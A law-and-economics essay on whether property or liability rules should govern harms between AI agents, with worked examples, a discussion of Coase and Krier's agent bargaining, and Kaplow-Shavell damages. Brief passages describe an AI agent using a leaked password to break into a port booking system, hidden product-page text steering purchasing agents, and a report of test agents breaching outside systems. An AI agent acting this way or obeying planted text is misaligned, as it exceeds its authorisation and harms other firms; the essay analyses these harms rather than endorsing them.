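# Property Rules or Liability Rules for Harms Between AI Agents

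## Harms between AI agents and the rules that could govern them

Property rules and liability rules are two ways of protecting people from harm by others. Under a property rule, nobody may do the harm without first buying the potential victim's consent at a price the victim accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may do the harm but must pay an amount set by a court or some other third party. Lawyers and economists have argued since the early 1970s about which rule suits which conflict, mostly with factories, cattle and car accidents in mind. The same question now arises for AI agents, which can damage one another when they work for different firms but use the same services, read each other's output and trade in the same markets. The law could let a firm whose agent would be harmed forbid the harm until someone buys its permission, or it could require the firm to put up with the harm and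 collect damages. Lawmakers could also tax the harmful act or ban it outright.

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions for someone with little step-by-step direction. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes developers working towards agents that could take an instruction as loose as "make a million dollars on a retail website" and carry it out alone. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Lawyers and economists also use "agent" for a human representative, which is what the word means in the older literature. An externality is a cost or benefit that an action imposes on someone who did not agree to it and is not paid for it. For example, if a firm's agent floods a shared service with requests, the firm counts its own gain and its own bill but not the delay to other users, which is the externality.

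### Four kinds of harm

Congestion of a shared service is the plainest case. GitHub, where many programmers store their code, had trouble keeping up with its traffic in 2026. *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026) reported in August that a new peak in traffic had caused "capacity failures" that led to an outage. *GitHub，被AI 打穿了* (宇航猿, 2026), a Chinese account of the site's earlier troubles, ties the load to AI agents. It reports that GitHub handled about 1 billion commits (saved changes to code) in all of 2025, and 275 million in a single week of 2026. The site had at least eight major outages in the first three months of 2026.

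The link between any one agent and any one outage is weak, though. GitHub's own engineers set off the failure of 9 February by cutting the refresh time of a cache of user settings from twelve hours to two. The resulting burst of rewriting overloaded a central database. GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, blamed the run of outages on fast growth in load, services so tightly coupled that a local fault spread, and weak protection against clients that behave abnormally. A firm whose software release stalled that night would have struggled to identify whose agents, if anyone's, had caused the delay.

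Agents act on what they read, so one party can also harm another by corrupting its data or instructions. A seller might hide text in a product page, invisible to human shoppers, that instructs any purchasing agent to order the maximum quantity. If an agent complies, its principal pays for stock it does not want. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists "a poisoned document that becomes an action" among the failures that start in one layer of an AI system and spread to others. The harm can also be unintentional, as when an agent writes wrong stock figures into a shared database and misleads every other agent that relies on them.

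Intrusion into another party's system is a different kind of harm. Suppose a haulier's agent is told to secure an early slot at a port. It finds the booking system full, tries a password that leaked elsewhere, gets in, and moves the haulier's lorries ahead of those another firm's agent had booked. The other firm loses its slots, and the port can no longer trust its records.

In a shared market, agents can cause harm through their effect on prices. Hadfield and Koh point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and which automated trading programs probably made worse. Those programs were far simpler than today's agents, but the same mechanism applies. If many firms run copies of one agent, the copies make the same mistake at the same time, so their errors do not cancel out. Hadfield and Koh also cite laboratory and field evidence that independent pricing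 algorithms can settle on prices above the competitive level, at customers' expense. Many market losses, however, call for no remedy. When an agent undercuts a rival, the rival loses business but customers pay less, and the law ordinarily does not compensate the rival.

### Who answers for an agent

No agent in these examples can sue or owe anybody money. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), the law currently treats AI as property, with no rights or duties, so it incurs no direct liability. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel on how English law applies to new technology, started from the same premise in a July 2026 statement. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the panel concluded that responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use the system. The panel thought it "highly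 likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen acts of that kind. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but may still contest causation, foreseeability and its share of the fault.

When two agents come into conflict, the parties to the dispute are therefore their principals. Identifying the principal can be hard. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the literature, reports the legal scholar Anat Lior's view that one agent may have several principals, including its developer and deployer, who could be jointly liable. Two firms whose agents meet on a third firm's platform may also have no contract with each other. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that, for cases with several AI agents,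 the Taskforce did not settle how contracts that divide the risk in advance fit with the general law of negligence, agency and vicarious liability (liability for what someone else does on one's behalf).

Hadfield and Koh discuss another approach, in which agents would become legal persons, as corporations did, and own assets that a court could seize. That would change who pays for a harm, but someone would still have to decide whether the victim can forbid the harmful act (a property rule) or only collect compensation for it (a liability rule).

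### Two decisions and four rules

The standard framework for that choice comes from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). The paper begins with conflicts in which two people want incompatible things, such as when one neighbour wants to make noise and the other wants silence. If the state favours neither, the stronger or shrewder of the two wins, so lawmakers and judges have to decide which side gets the *entitlement*, meaning which side prevails.

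The second decision is how to protect the entitlement. Under a property rule, the entitlement changes hands only by voluntary sale. A court enforces the rule with an injunction, an order to stop, and the state does not have to decide what the entitlement is worth. Under a liability rule, anyone who pays a value set by the state may take or destroy the entitlement, even if the holder would have asked for more. An inalienability rule forbids the sale even when buyer and seller are both willing. All three rules can protect the same object. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a neighbour who wants a house must buy it from its owner, the government can take it for public use and pay compensation, and the owner cannot validly sell it while drunk.

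With inalienability set aside for a moment, two possible holders and two kinds of protection give four combinations.

| | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim holds the entitlement** | Victim's veto: the injurer must stop unless the victim sells permission | Victim's right to damages: the injurer may continue if it pays the victim a sum the court sets |
| **Injurer holds the entitlement** | The injurer may continue unless the victim buys it off, at a price the injurer accepts | The injurer may continue unless the victim pays it a sum the court sets |

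Lawyers had long worked with three of these. Nobody had described the one in the bottom right corner, where the victim can force the injurer to stop but has to compensate it. Krier and Schwab (1995), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, recount how the Supreme Court of Arizona hit on nearly the same thing in the same year, apparently unaware of the article. A developer had extended a retirement town towards an existing cattle feedlot until only 500 feet separated them, and the flies and the smell made the houses hard to sell. The court ordered the feedlot to go and the developer to pay a reasonable part of the cost of moving or closing it. (Strictly, the fourth combination would have let the developer choose between paying and putting up with the cattle. The court gave it no choice.)

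Kennedy and Fisher (2006), in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed*, count six options, because the law could also forbid either side from selling its entitlement. If victims cannot sell their right to be free from a harm, the harmful act is in practice banned. Calabresi and Melamed saw a case for such rules where a sale would hurt too many third parties for them to bargain for themselves, or where nobody can put an acceptable price on the harm.

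They also asked why the law does not use liability rules for everything and charge a thief the value of what he steals. Part of their answer is that a court's valuation only approximates what the thing is worth to its owner, so a thief's willingness to pay that sum does not prove that he values it more. The thief also knew what he would take and from whom, so he could have made an offer, whereas a driver cannot negotiate in advance with a pedestrian he has never met. By this reasoning, the agent that breaks into the port's booking system is like the thief, because it could have asked the port first. The agent that slows a shared service is more like a polluter, who may know whom he harms but have too many victims to negotiate with, and who may or may not be the one able to avoid the harm most cheaply.

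### Two firms and one service

Firm A's purchasing agent checks prices through a data service that firm B's scheduling agent also depends on. A gains 100 a day when its agent queries at full speed instead of slowly, but B's agent then has to wait, which costs B 60 a day. Suppose for now that both firms know these figures, a court could establish them without error, and making a deal costs nothing.

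A's agent keeps querying at full speed under all four rules, because A would lose 100 by slowing down and B loses only 60 from the querying. If B has a veto, A needs its permission, and any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off, so they settle on one, say 80. If B has only a right to damages, A pays 60 and continues. If A may continue unless B buys it off, B will offer at most 60 and A will accept no less than 100, so they make no deal. If B may stop A by paying a price the court sets, an accurate court sets it at 100, and B will not pay that to avoid a loss of 60.

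Now suppose the delay costs B 140 a day. The querying then stops under every rule. If B has a veto, it wants at least 140 for its permission, and A will not pay more than 100. If A must pay damages, it would owe 140 for a gain of 100, so it slows its agent down. If A has the right to continue, B pays it to stop, either at a negotiated price between 100 and 140, say 120, or at the court's price of 100.

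After payments, the two firms end up as follows, compared with a day of slow querying and no payments.

| Rule | Harm of 60: querying continues | Harm of 140: querying stops |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's veto | A +20, B +20 | A 0, B 0 |
| Victim's right to damages | A +40, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| Injurer may continue unless bought off | A +100, B −60 | A +120, B −120 |
| Injurer may continue unless victim pays set price | A +100, B −60 | A +100, B −100 |

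Each pair in the middle column adds up to 40, and each pair on the right adds up to 0, compared with a loss of 40 if the querying had continued. The choice of rule shifts wealth between the firms but doesn't change their conduct. For the two property rules, this is the argument the economist Ronald Coase made in 1960, and it depends entirely on bargaining being free. For the two liability rules, it depends on the court being accurate. The result also assumes that each firm values fast service the same regardless of which firm starts with the entitlement. Calabresi and Melamed point out that this can fail, because the entitlement makes its holder richer and so perhaps willing to pay more.

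A ban would work differently from all four rules. If the harm is 140, the ban does no damage, because the querying should stop anyway. If the harm is 60, the ban loses 40 a day in value, and the firms are not allowed to negotiate an exception.

### When deals cost money and courts make mistakes

Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other party, negotiating with it and enforcing the bargain. Writers differ on what else the term includes. Calabresi and Melamed, for example, also assume perfect knowledge when they describe a world without transaction costs. Here the term excludes private information, so A and B still know each other's figures.

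Suppose the harm is again 60, B has the veto, and arranging a day's permission costs 50 in staff time and lawyers' fees. The permission is worth only 40 to the two firms together, so they don't arrange it, A's agent slows down, and the 40 is lost. If arranging the deal costs 1, it goes through and the firms divide 39. A year-long contract would spread the 50 over many days, so the example fits conflicts whose terms keep changing. The cost of arranging a deal can also keep harmful querying going. If the harm is 140 and A has the right to continue, paying A to give up that right would also be worth 40 to the firms together, but B won't spend 50 to arrange it, so the querying continues even though it does more harm than good.

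A judge who knew which firm should win could avoid the need for a deal by giving that firm the entitlement at the start. Calabresi and Melamed accept that such a judge would not need liability rules. They recommend damages for the ordinary case, in which bargaining is expensive and the judge is unsure who can avoid the harm more cheaply. The court sets the damages, and the injurer, who knows its own gain, decides whether the act is worth that amount.

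Later writers turned this into a firm maxim that property rules are better when transaction costs are low and liability rules are better when they are high. Krier and Schwab call the second half "virtual dogma" and think it mistaken. Following the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky, they object that it is realistic about bargainers but idealises judges, who also have to spend money to value a harm and may still get it wrong.

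The example of the two firms shows how much a court's error can cost. B now has a right to damages, and making a deal still costs 50, so the firms cannot correct the error afterwards. If the harm is 60 but the court puts it at 110, A will not pay 110 for a gain of 100, so it slows its agent down and the firms lose 40 a day between them. If the harm is 140 but the court puts it at 80, A pays the 80 and keeps 20, while B has an uncompensated loss of 60, so the joint loss is again 40. Either error costs the firms the same amount as B's veto did when it blocked their deal.

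Smaller mistakes may not do such damage. If the court estimates a harm of 60 at 95, A overpays by 35 but still keeps querying, as it should, because the estimate is below its gain of 100. The court therefore doesn't need an exact figure, and Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell have defended liability rules on the ground that even an estimate of the average harm is usually good enough. An error is more likely to lead A to the wrong decision when gain and harm are close, but little value is then lost.

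When bargaining costs little, the parties can also correct a court's error in setting damages. Suppose a deal costs 1. If the court has set damages at 110 for a harm of 60, A can offer B 80 to waive its claim. If the court has set them at 80 for a harm of 140, B can pay A 40 to stop. Krier and Schwab conclude that when private bargaining works, both kinds of rule work, and the choice mostly affects who pays. When bargaining fails, they consider liability rules better if courts assess harm well, but see no general reason to prefer either rule if courts assess it badly. Hylton (2005), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules, Once Again*, reports that newer analyses of bargaining incentives had refuted or severely weakened the first half of the maxim, that property rules do better when bargaining costs little.

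Krier and Schwab's own test is to add up, for each rule, the cost of arriving at a value and the cost of the mistakes that remain, and to pick the rule with the lower total. They doubted that judges could often apply it, because the conditions that make bargaining expensive, such as large numbers of people and hidden information, tend to make damages hard to assess as well. AI could reduce both problems. Software that negotiates in seconds might cut the cost of making a deal between A and B from 50 to 1. Detailed logs of what each agent did, and of how long the other one waited, might bring a court's estimate down from 110 to about 60. It is unclear whether the cost of bargaining or the error in the court's estimate will fall further.

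## The case for property rules and bargaining

Before 1960, economists who studied harm between neighbours mostly asked how to restrain the one who caused it. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, lists the remedies they proposed for a smoking factory: make the owner pay for the damage, tax the smoke, or keep factories out of residential districts. Coase thought these often led to bad results, because harm is reciprocal. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor at work. Silencing the machines would help the doctor but hurt the confectioner, so a court has to decide which of them may harm the other, and it should try to avoid the more serious harm. Likewise, an order that slows firm A's agent to protect firm B spares B a loss but imposes one on A.

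Coase next argues that with clear rights and free bargaining, conduct is the same whoever holds the right, as in the case of the two firms. His own example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year, three destroy 6, and a ton sells for $1. If the rancher is liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, so he forgoes $3 by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it is worth the extra $3.

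Bargaining can also lead the victim to change its behavior when that is the cheaper solution. In Coase's example, a farmer nets $2 from a piece of land on which a rancher's cattle do $3 of damage. A rancher who owes damages would pay up to $3 for the land to lie idle, and the farmer would accept anything over $2. A rule that only compensated the farmer would give him no reason to stop planting.

The same can happen with A and B. Suppose again that A gains 100 a day and B loses 140, but that B could avoid the delay by fetching its data overnight, at an extra cost of 30. If B collects full damages regardless, it has no reason to reschedule, and A slows down to avoid paying 140. If the firms negotiate, A can pay B 50 to work at night. A is then 50 a day better off than with slow querying, and B is 20 better off.

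Later economists turned this argument into the "Coase theorem". *The Coase Theorem* (Medema and Zerbe, 1998) distinguishes two versions. In the weak version, the parties reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the right. In the strong version, that outcome is also the same whoever starts with the right. The strong version fails more easily, for example when newcomers can acquire a valuable right without buying it. If any firm whose agent has to wait for a shared service could charge the firms that slow it down, some firms might send agents there partly to collect the charge. The service would then have more users than if the right had gone to the firms causing the delay. Land doesn't have this problem, because a newcomer has to buy a plot and so pays for the rights that come with it. Agents are easy to create, so to avoid the problem, rights of this kind would have to attach to something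 scarce, such as a fixed number of accounts.

Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". The transaction costs he listed don't include private information, such as one side hiding what the right is worth to it. Because transaction costs can stop the parties from trading a right after the law assigns it, Coase wanted courts to weigh the economic consequences when they assigned it. He also considered putting both activities under one owner, regulating them, and doing nothing. He thought regulation was most likely to help where smoke reached many people. He believed that economists generally overrated regulation, but added that this belief could not show how far regulation should go.

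In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) described the Coase theorem as a "stepping stone" towards the study of economies with transaction costs. In such economies, he said, the law should give rights to those who can use them most productively, and should keep the cost of transferring them low. This supports clear, tradable rights wherever trade is practicable, but it doesn't justify assuming that trade will happen.

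### Agents that post prices

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI agents could bring real bargaining much closer to Coase's benchmark. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. (He is not the Krier of Krier and Schwab.) He thinks people accept blunt regulation mainly because millions of them cannot find out what the others want, negotiate with them, and enforce the results. His idea of transaction costs therefore includes the cost of discovering preferences, which Coase did not list. Following Friedrich Hayek, he adds that a regulator can never know what each household would tolerate and at what price.

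Krier's proposal starts with a personal agent that learns its principal's preferences in detail, such as that she tolerates loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday, and that her child has asthma. The agent broadcasts a price for diesel lorries to enter her street. When a delivery lorry's agent plans its route, it works out whether it is cheaper to pay this "clean air fee" to her and her neighbours or to go another way. Prices change with circumstances, so if a woman in labour needs the fastest route to hospital, the other agents drop their prices to zero or even pay to clear the road. Small debts aren't worth a lawsuit, so Krier relies on automated escrow, in which software holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed, and on reputation systems that expose agents that cheat.

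Legally this is a property rule, and firm B's agent could do the same with A. It might charge a high price for full-speed querying at 9 a.m. and almost nothing at 3 a.m. A's agent would then move whatever work could wait to the cheaper hours, without a court having to estimate the cost of B's delay.

Krier's essay is a proposal for a system that nobody has built on this scale, and the lorry is one of its harder cases. A lorry can drive down a public street without paying, so somebody has to notice it, identify its owner and collect the money. The scheme may work better for agents that meet on a shared service. There, the operator's software can block A's full-speed queries until the payment clears, so usually nobody has to collect a debt afterwards.

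Krier concedes that agents can trade rights but cannot decide who should have them at the start, for example whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. He treats this as a collective political choice, and would begin with the rights that centuries of court decisions have settled. He also accepts that wealth affects the results. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash, even if the pollution does more harm than good. People also tend to ask more for a right they hold than they would pay to acquire it, so rights can stay with whoever gets them first even when bargaining is easy. Krier suggests public subsidies so that everyone can afford a competent agent, and he would settle some community questions by equal votes rather than willingness to pay.

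Krier thinks the system would still need the state. If the haulage company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, a court has to enforce the agreement. Some harms also have no acceptable price, and someone who wants to release a pathogen won't bargain, so Krier leaves catastrophic risks to outright prohibition. For residents who demand absurd sums, he suggests solutions including pooled offers and a tax on the price each person claims.

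### Two firms that learn by trial

Krier assumes that agents know what things are worth to their principals. The standard Coase theorem assumes that each party knows its own gains and losses, and usually the other's as well. In *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024) prove a version of the theorem for two parties who start out knowing neither their own gains and losses nor each other's.

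In this model, an "upstream" player and a "downstream" player each choose one of several actions in every round. The upstream player's average payoff depends only on its own action, while the downstream player's depends on both actions, so the harm runs in one direction. Payoffs vary at random, and each player learns only by trying actions and seeing what it earns. A pair of strategies counts as efficient if the gap between the players' total payoff and the best they could have achieved together, averaged over all rounds, goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

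They first suppose that no payments are possible. The upstream player follows a "no-regret" strategy, meaning that its own average shortfall from its best action goes to zero. If the action it likes best is not the one that is best for both together, the joint loss grows in proportion to time. Let G be the least the two lose together each time the upstream player takes its favourite action, g the least it gives up by taking any other, and R its total shortfall while learning. Over T rounds, the joint loss is then at least

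T × G − R × (G ÷ g).

In the case of A and B with a harm of 140, G is 40 and g is 100. Suppose A's agent tries slow querying on 20 of 1,000 days, so R is 2,000. The formula gives 40,000 − 800 = 39,200, or 40 for each of the 980 days of fast querying. The result is worse if A learns better, because A then settles on fast querying sooner.

Next, the downstream player may offer a payment for a particular action. It doesn't know how much is enough, so it searches. Suppose B knows only that A's price for slowing down is between 0 and 180. B offers 90 for many rounds, and A's agent mostly keeps querying fast. B then offers 135, and A's agent mostly slows down. The next offer is about 112, and the search closes in on 100. Each offer has to last many rounds because A's agent is still learning which actions earn it the most. Once B has an estimate for every action, it adds a small margin to each and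 uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find which combination of actions leaves it best off after the payment.

With this method, the average joint loss goes to zero. When the upstream player uses UCB, a common learning algorithm, the bound on the total loss grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power three-quarters. That is slow, since halving the bound on the average loss takes about sixteen times as many rounds. The paper's simulation ran for five million rounds with ten possible actions. Without payments, the upstream firm settled on the output best for itself, and with payments it moved to the output best for both. Five million rounds would take about two months at one a second and over 13,000 years at one a day. The method therefore suits software that interacts constantly, if conditions stay the same for long enough.

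The model also leaves out much of what makes bargaining hard. It has only two parties, and offers cost nothing to make and bind whoever makes them. The upstream player accepts any offer that its experience shows to be profitable and never holds out for a better one. It has a reason to hold out, because the search finds the lowest payment it will accept, which leaves nearly all the gain from the deal to the other side. A's owners might notice this and instruct their agent to hold out for 130.

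*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) extends the result to settings where today's actions change tomorrow's conditions, as when a backlog of requests carries over to the next day. The mechanism also depends on a party that learns from its payoffs in a fairly regular way.

The theorem supports tradable entitlements but does not show who should hold them. In its main version, the injurer has the right to act and the victim pays it to change. Scheid and colleagues show in an appendix that the method works equally well if the victim has the right and the injurer pays, so the case for giving the victim a veto needs other arguments. The theorem also does not show that bargaining beats damages or a tax, because the comparison is with a world without payments.

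### Value that a court cannot see

The legal scholar Richard Epstein, one of the best-known defenders of property rules, accepts in *The Clear View of The Cathedral* (1997) that the choice of rule would hardly matter if disputes cost nothing to resolve. In practice, owners may hold out for more and courts may misjudge a loss, so the choice depends on which problem is worse. According to Smith's summary in *Property and Property Rules* (2004), Epstein thinks that courts paying victims too little is usually a bigger problem than victims holding out.

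Henry Smith, also a legal scholar, explains why courts' errors in valuing property don't average out. He imagines an owner who buys land because she thinks a rock formation on it will attract tourists in twenty years. If anyone may take the land and pay damages, she has to persuade a judge that her hunch is worth money, or pay the taker to go away. The judge has good reason to doubt her, since every owner would like to exaggerate. If she loses part of the gain whenever she is right, she has less reason to look for such opportunities. A veto lets her keep the land and find out whether she was right. An AI company that collects unusual data for a product nobody has yet thought of is in much the same position.

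Smith also attacks Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's reply that damages equal to the average harm are good enough. To compute an average, a court has to know which cases belong together, and that knowledge is often missing or hard to get. Even if the average is correct, people can pick out the cases in which it is too low. Suppose that three in four reserved slots at a port are worth 100 to the firms that booked them and the rest are worth 40, and that a court, unable to tell them apart, sets damages at the average of 85. A rival firm would get nine-tenths as much from any slot as its holder does, and the rival's agent can tell the slots apart. The agent takes only the more valuable ones, so the rival pays 85 for a slot worth 90 to it and 100 to the holder. Each time, the rival gains 5 and the holder loses 15. If the holder could refuse, it would keep the slot, because the rival would never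 offer 100. The objection becomes stronger as software makes it easier to find cases in which damages are too low.

Holders who expect compensation to be too low will also spend money protecting themselves. Smith mentions fences, alarms and secrecy agreements, and warns of an arms race if takers invest in getting around these protections. A reliable veto would make some of this spending unnecessary. This argument is weaker for computer systems, because their owners need passwords and monitoring anyway to guard against intruders whom no court can reach.

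### A boundary instead of a valuation

Smith also argues that property rules limit what everyone else has to know. The owner of a house may cook or read in it, but the law doesn't list these uses or compare them with what an intruder had in mind. It sets a boundary and requires everyone else to keep out. This rule is easy to obey because a stranger only has to know which side of the boundary he is on, and easy to enforce because a court only has to find out whether he crossed it. Smith calls this approach "exclusion" and contrasts it with "governance", which regulates uses one by one.

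In 1997 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld $100,000 in punitive damages against a company that had moved a trailer home across someone's land, although the compensatory damages were only nominal. The owners had refused every offer, partly because of a mistaken belief about the law, but this did not help the company. Smith uses the case to show how far the law is from the common view among economists that liability rules are usually better. *Optional Law in Property* reports property scholars' objection that the newer analyses favouring liability rules even where bargaining is easy rely on examples from outside property law.

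Merrill and Smith (2011) say in *Making Coasean Property More Coasean* that Coase pictured property as a bundle of particular uses permitted by government, and that his own insight about transaction costs shows the limits of this picture. If information were free, it wouldn't matter whether the law protected a whole thing or a long list of its uses. Because information is costly, a simple boundary around the thing has an advantage.

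Software has boundaries of this kind. The haulier's agent that used a leaked password could tell that it had no permission to enter the booking system without knowing what any slot was worth. An agent can check for permission in a fraction of a second. Under a liability rule, it would have to estimate the harm to every other user of the system to decide whether entry was worthwhile, which is far harder. The case for a veto over intrusion is therefore strong even if agents turn out to be poor negotiators.

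The case is less clear for other harms, and its defenders accept limits. One defender, Epstein (2019), applies traditional law to connected devices such as driverless cars and drones in *Liability Rules in the Internet of Things*. He wants anyone who injures a stranger or damages a stranger's property to pay, whether or not they were careful. For harm that hasn't happened yet, he says there are "no hard and fast rules" and leaves injunctions to the court's discretion, so victims would not automatically get an order to stop.

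Smith allows that detailed rules, and liability rules with them, become more worthwhile as the stakes in a conflict rise. Pollution is his example, and shared pastures are another, because everyone there has a right to enter and the dispute is about how much each may take. A Swiss village ruled in 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the alpine pasture than he could feed through the winter. Limits on how many requests an agent may send work the same way. The right to exclude still helps, because an operator that can shut agents out can make such limits a condition of entry, without a court valuing anyone's use. But a veto for B over A's queries would require someone to decide how much delay invades B's rights, because both agents are inside the boundary with permission. Smith wants boundaries to spare courts this sort of measurement.

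## The case for liability rules and damages

A veto protects a victim only if the victim has time to use it. One firm's agent can overwrite a shared file before another firm's agent next opens it, and the two firms may never have heard of each other until then. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that agents under test had breached outside organisations' systems.

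Once a harm has happened, an injunction can only prevent a repeat. Smith points out that a court cannot restore a crushed hand. A property rule for past harms would therefore have to be extra damages or criminal penalties, set high enough that nobody acts without consent. The law often imposes these for deliberate wrongs, but Smith thinks they could lead to excessive precautions against accidents. A firm that risked ruin whenever its agent delayed a stranger's agent might switch its own off, even if the agent's work was worth far more than the losses from the delay.

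### When a deal would cost too much

Calabresi and Melamed use accidents to argue for damages, which remove the need to negotiate over an injury before or after it happens. If everyone had a property right not to be injured, people whose activities might injure others would have to buy the right to do so in advance. Negotiating with everyone at risk would cost so much that many worthwhile activities would stop. Negotiating afterwards would be no easier, because someone who has lost an arm can plausibly say that he would never have sold it at the price offered.

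The argument also applies to deals that are possible but expensive. In another of their examples, the residents of a town would together pay $10 million for a park on land that its 1,000 owners value at $8 million. Suppose it would cost $1.5 million to get the owners to reveal their real prices and to keep out residents who had not paid. A private deal would still yield a gain of $0.5 million. But if officials can value the land and the benefits for less than $1.5 million, a compulsory purchase produces the same park more cheaply.

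Sometimes a liability rule replaces an owner's veto only while an emergency lasts. Smith discusses a 1910 Minnesota case in which a shipowner kept his vessel tied to a dock during a storm, damaging the dock. The court held that he had acted reasonably but had to pay for the damage. An agent might similarly use a server past its allotted time because stopping halfway would corrupt its principal's records. By the same reasoning, the agent could finish, but its principal would have to compensate the next user for the delay. Smith stresses that this exception is narrow.

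### Damages equal to the average harm

Kaplow and Shavell's *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules* (1996) shows that for some important externalities, damages do better than property rules even if the court knows little about the harm. This is because the injurer knows its own gain, and damages make it use that knowledge.

Suppose that each day firm A's gain from querying at full speed is equally likely to be 20, 50, 70 or 100. The harm to firm B is equally likely to be 30 or 90, independent of A's gain. A knows its gain each morning, but the court knows only that the harm averages 60. The firms cannot negotiate.

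| Rule | When A queries at full speed | Average joint gain per day |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's veto | Never | 0 |
| Injurer has a free hand | Every day | 0 |
| Damages of 60 | When it gains 70 or 100 | 12.5 |
| Orders from a judge who knows everything | When its gain exceeds that day's harm | 17.5 |

If A can query freely, it gains 60 on an average day and B loses 60, so their average joint gain is zero. The veto avoids the harm but also gives up the days on which querying is worth 100 to A. Damages of 60 stop the querying on days when A gains less than 60 from it and allow it on days when A gains more. This still leads to some mistakes. When A gains 50 and the harm is 30, A slows down even though its gain exceeds the harm. When A gains 70 and the harm is 90, A carries on at a joint loss of 20.

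Kaplow and Shavell point out that very high damages amount to a veto. Likewise, a free hand amounts to damages of zero. A court choosing between the two property rules is therefore choosing between the two most extreme prices, and a rough estimate of the harm will usually be a better price than either. In the example, damages of 45 or 80 would still produce a joint gain of 10 a day. Seb Krier's objection to regulators, that they cannot know what everyone wants and at what price, has less force against a liability rule, because the court has to estimate B's loss but not A's gain.

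The result depends on harm being unrelated to gain. Suppose both firms are busy on the same days, so that the harm is 90 when A gains 70 or 100 and 30 when A gains 20 or 50. Damages of 60 now produce a joint loss of 2.5 a day, which is worse than a veto. The court can fix this by charging 90 on busy days and 30 on quiet ones, which raises the joint gain to 7.5. The court would need records of when the service was busy, which operators of shared services often already keep.

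Kaplow and Shavell also question whether property rules are better when the parties can bargain, since each side may hide what the right is worth to it. Their case for damages is strong where the parties could not have made a deal, and it does not depend on this argument about bargaining.

### Why possessions are different

Kaplow and Shavell mainly aim to explain why the law uses liability rules for pollution and car accidents but property rules for people's possessions. They don't want thieves to be able to keep what they steal by paying for it. Two of the difficulties with damages for possessions are that many people may try to take the same thing and that the owner may take it back.

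Suppose firm B has reserved a block of computing time worth 100 to it, and a court would value the block at 85. Firm C would gain 90 from the block, so it takes the block and pays 85. B could have offered C a little over 5 to stay away, but firms D and E could then have threatened to take the block too. B could also take the block back and pay 85 itself, after which C could take it again. The payments cancel out, both firms spend effort on each round, and the law never determines who keeps the block.

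Ayres and Balkin (1996), in *Legal Entitlements as Auctions*, propose letting each side retake the entitlement at successively higher prices. If C takes the block for 85 and the next price is 95, B will pay that to take the block back. C values the block at 90, so it will not pay more than 95 to retake it. The block ends up with the firm that values it most, as in an auction. But C has paid 85 and received 95, so it gains 10 even though it could not keep the block. This might encourage other firms to try the same.

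Lawmakers have seldom let people take first and pay later. Smith describes an 1855 California law that let gold miners enter farmland if they paid for the damage. Even then, a miner first had to post a bond that a justice of the peace approved. The state's supreme court interpreted the law narrowly and struck it down in 1860.

An agent's accounts and reserved computing time resemble possessions. Many other agents might want them, and only one can use a given block of time. Delay on a shared service is more like pollution, because one agent gains from its own queries but not from the delay they cause another. Harms involving data can be of either kind. An agent that copies a firm's secret price list takes something valuable, as a thief does, and the firm cannot get the secrecy back. An agent that accidentally writes false figures into a shared database gains nothing from the error, so the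 harm is closer to a car accident. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning supports damages for the delay and the false figures. For the taking of accounts, computing time or secrets, it supports a property rule, as does Smith's argument for boundaries.

### How liability affects precautions

Damages also affect how carefully people act. Under *strict liability*, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires, a level called due care. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, compares the two rules using an example of an accident that costs the victim 100. The accident has a 15% chance of happening if the injurer takes no care. Spending 3 on care reduces the chance to 10%, and spending 6 reduces it to 8%. Moderate care is best because the total of care and expected harm is 13, compared with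 15 for no care and 14 for high care.

Strict liability and negligence both lead an injurer to take moderate care. A strictly liable injurer bears the cost of both care and accidents, and so chooses the level of care with the lowest total cost. Under negligence, if the court sets due care at the moderate level, an injurer who spends 3 on care owes no damages, while one who spends nothing can expect to pay 15.

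Negligence requires more of the court than strict liability does, because the court has to find out how much care the injurer took and how much was worthwhile. A court can measure a driver's speed but not how often he looked in his mirror. It could check whether a firm had limited its agent's rate of queries, but perhaps not how closely its engineers had watched for odd behaviour. A strictly liable injurer has a reason to take both kinds of precaution, because it pays for the harm regardless of how much care the court finds it took.

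Strict liability and negligence also differ in how much of an activity they allow. Suppose someone gains 40 from doing something once, 20 from doing it again and 9 from doing it a third time. Each time costs 3 in care and causes an average of 10 in harm. It is best to stop after two, and under strict liability people do. Under negligence they go on to a third, because a careful injurer pays only the 3. This could matter a great deal for AI agents, because a firm that has paid for a careful agent can run thousands of copies cheaply, and under negligence it would pay nothing for the harm they still cause.

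### When the victim could have prevented the harm

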